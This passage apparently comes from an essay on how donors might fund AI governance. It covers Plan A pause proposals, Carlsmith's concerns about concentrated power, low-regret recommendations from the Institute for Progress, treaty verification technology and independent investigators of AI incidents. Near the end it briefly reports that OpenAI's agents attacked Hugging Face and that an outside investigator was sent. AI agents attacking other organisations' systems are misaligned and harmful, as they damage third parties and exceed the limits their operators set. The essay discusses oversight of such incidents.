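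Carlsmith's figures suggest the time could be much shorter. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1.5% of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in about four years. The estimates are not directly comparable, because the monitored developers in Plan A would keep advancing for several years. Algorithms would also probably improve more slowly in a project with so little compute. But according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan would require developers to publish their algorithms, and a secret project could use them.

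The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor AI development but not how they would make decisions together. A member of the plan's team replied in the comments on *AI 2040* that transparency would be a large improvement even if governments had to settle disputes case by case, and invited critics to propose something better. The objection is still serious, because someone must have the authority to raise a capability limit.

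A donor can help get the technology for monitoring a treaty between the United States and China ready before the governments want it, though no donor can buy the treaty itself. Alexander says he has recommended grants for this purpose. If having the technology ready raised the chance of a ten-year delay by one percentage point, a number invented for illustration, it would add about 36 days of expected delay. The technology would also be unlikely to speed up AI if the treaty never came.

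### Who controls the brakes

Carlsmith's main worry about restraining AI is that it could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator doesn't have to own the technology, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. But rival countries have no neutral body that both would trust with their developers' secrets, so governments might merge their projects, or one country might use military superiority to enforce the rules on everyone else. Searching for secret research on algorithms could also require surveillance that is itself frightening.

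He thinks governments could probably sustain a pause for a few years but not for decades, and that even a perfectly run pause would have drawbacks. If the risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1% a year, and safe superintelligence would remove it, another year of delay must lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile for humanity's survival. When he also considers the deaths of people now alive, the required reduction is closer to one percentage point. He expects the first few years of delay to pass this test easily. Later years might not, so he wants rules that allow development to resume once developers meet safety standards.

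Carlsmith's argument suggests that donors should ask who would control a mechanism for slowing AI before they pay to build it, though he doesn't give donors advice himself. A donor could support several independent oversight bodies instead of one, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and monitoring methods that show whether a data centre is following the rules without revealing its owner's algorithms. These precautions would make a slowdown harder to organise quickly, so a donor who expects dangerous AI within two years might reasonably accept fewer of them.

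### Measures useful at any pace

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, doubt that the benefits of deliberately slowing AI outweigh the harms. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with colleagues in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, they look for measures that would be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own research. They also want these measures to avoid penalising careful developers, slowing the spread of existing AI or creating a regulator that others could misuse. If AI research became too dangerous, they would have companies move staff and compute from the riskiest work to safety and practical applications.

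They want the government to prepare partly because they fear that a frightened public would otherwise demand crude measures, such as broad bans on data centres. They propose spending at least $84 million a year on the US government's AI testing centre and $80 million a year on a system that detects new diseases early. The detection system would be valuable in any pandemic, whether or not AI had caused it.

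Technology for verifying AI agreements is the item on the list best suited to a large donor. Fist and colleagues say that barely 50 people in the world work on it, even by optimistic counts. They propose a consortium that philanthropists could start without the government, although they expect government involvement to be crucial. The consortium would pay for test equipment, with an ideal cluster costing perhaps tens of millions of dollars, and eventually for a data centre whose activities outsiders could check. It would also offer prizes, including in a competition where teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips and earn money by cheating undetected or by catching others who cheated.

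A prize limits the donor's financial loss, since she pays only for a solution. It can still backfire, because a method of cheating that a team discovers could also be useful to a government that wants to break a real agreement. Even so, verification looks like a strong choice for a donor who is unsure whether AI should slow down. This is an inference from the overlap between three positions: Plan A depends on verification, Carlsmith wants the option to slow down, and Fist and colleagues think verification is worth developing despite their doubts about slowing.

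The export controls on the list are harder to call low-regret. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China from about eight months to possibly more than two years, which they say would give the United States time to deal with risks and more leverage in negotiations. But tighter controls could also strengthen China's own chip industry and make cooperation harder. A donor worried about race dynamics could fund the work on verification and disease detection without supporting the controls.

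### Paying for investigators

Independent investigation of AI accidents is useful at almost any pace of AI development. If AI advances quickly, governments need early warning of problems, and if it advances slowly, they have longer to act on the findings. Most reports would come too late only if AI became dangerous within months.

In November 2025, for example, Coefficient granted Redwood Research $36 million. That was eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so Redwood already had an expert to send when OpenAI needed outside help. By the delay formula, spending the same money on chips would have delayed AI by about 16 minutes.

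According to TNW, Berger argues that philanthropy can fund such work sooner than governments can, and that developers should not regulate themselves. He adds that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. But Redwood's researcher could investigate only because OpenAI gave him access, and another developer might refuse. Fist and colleagues support a proposed federal law that would make developers report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. Officials would then at least know when an investigation was needed, though investigators would still need a right of access.

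An investigation can backfire too. A detailed report might help someone repeat an attack, but investigators can reduce this risk by giving technical details only to the people who need to fix the problem. A reassuring report might protect a developer that deserved more scrutiny. A donor can make this less likely by promising several years of funding, so that investigators can criticise a developer without fearing for next year's budget.
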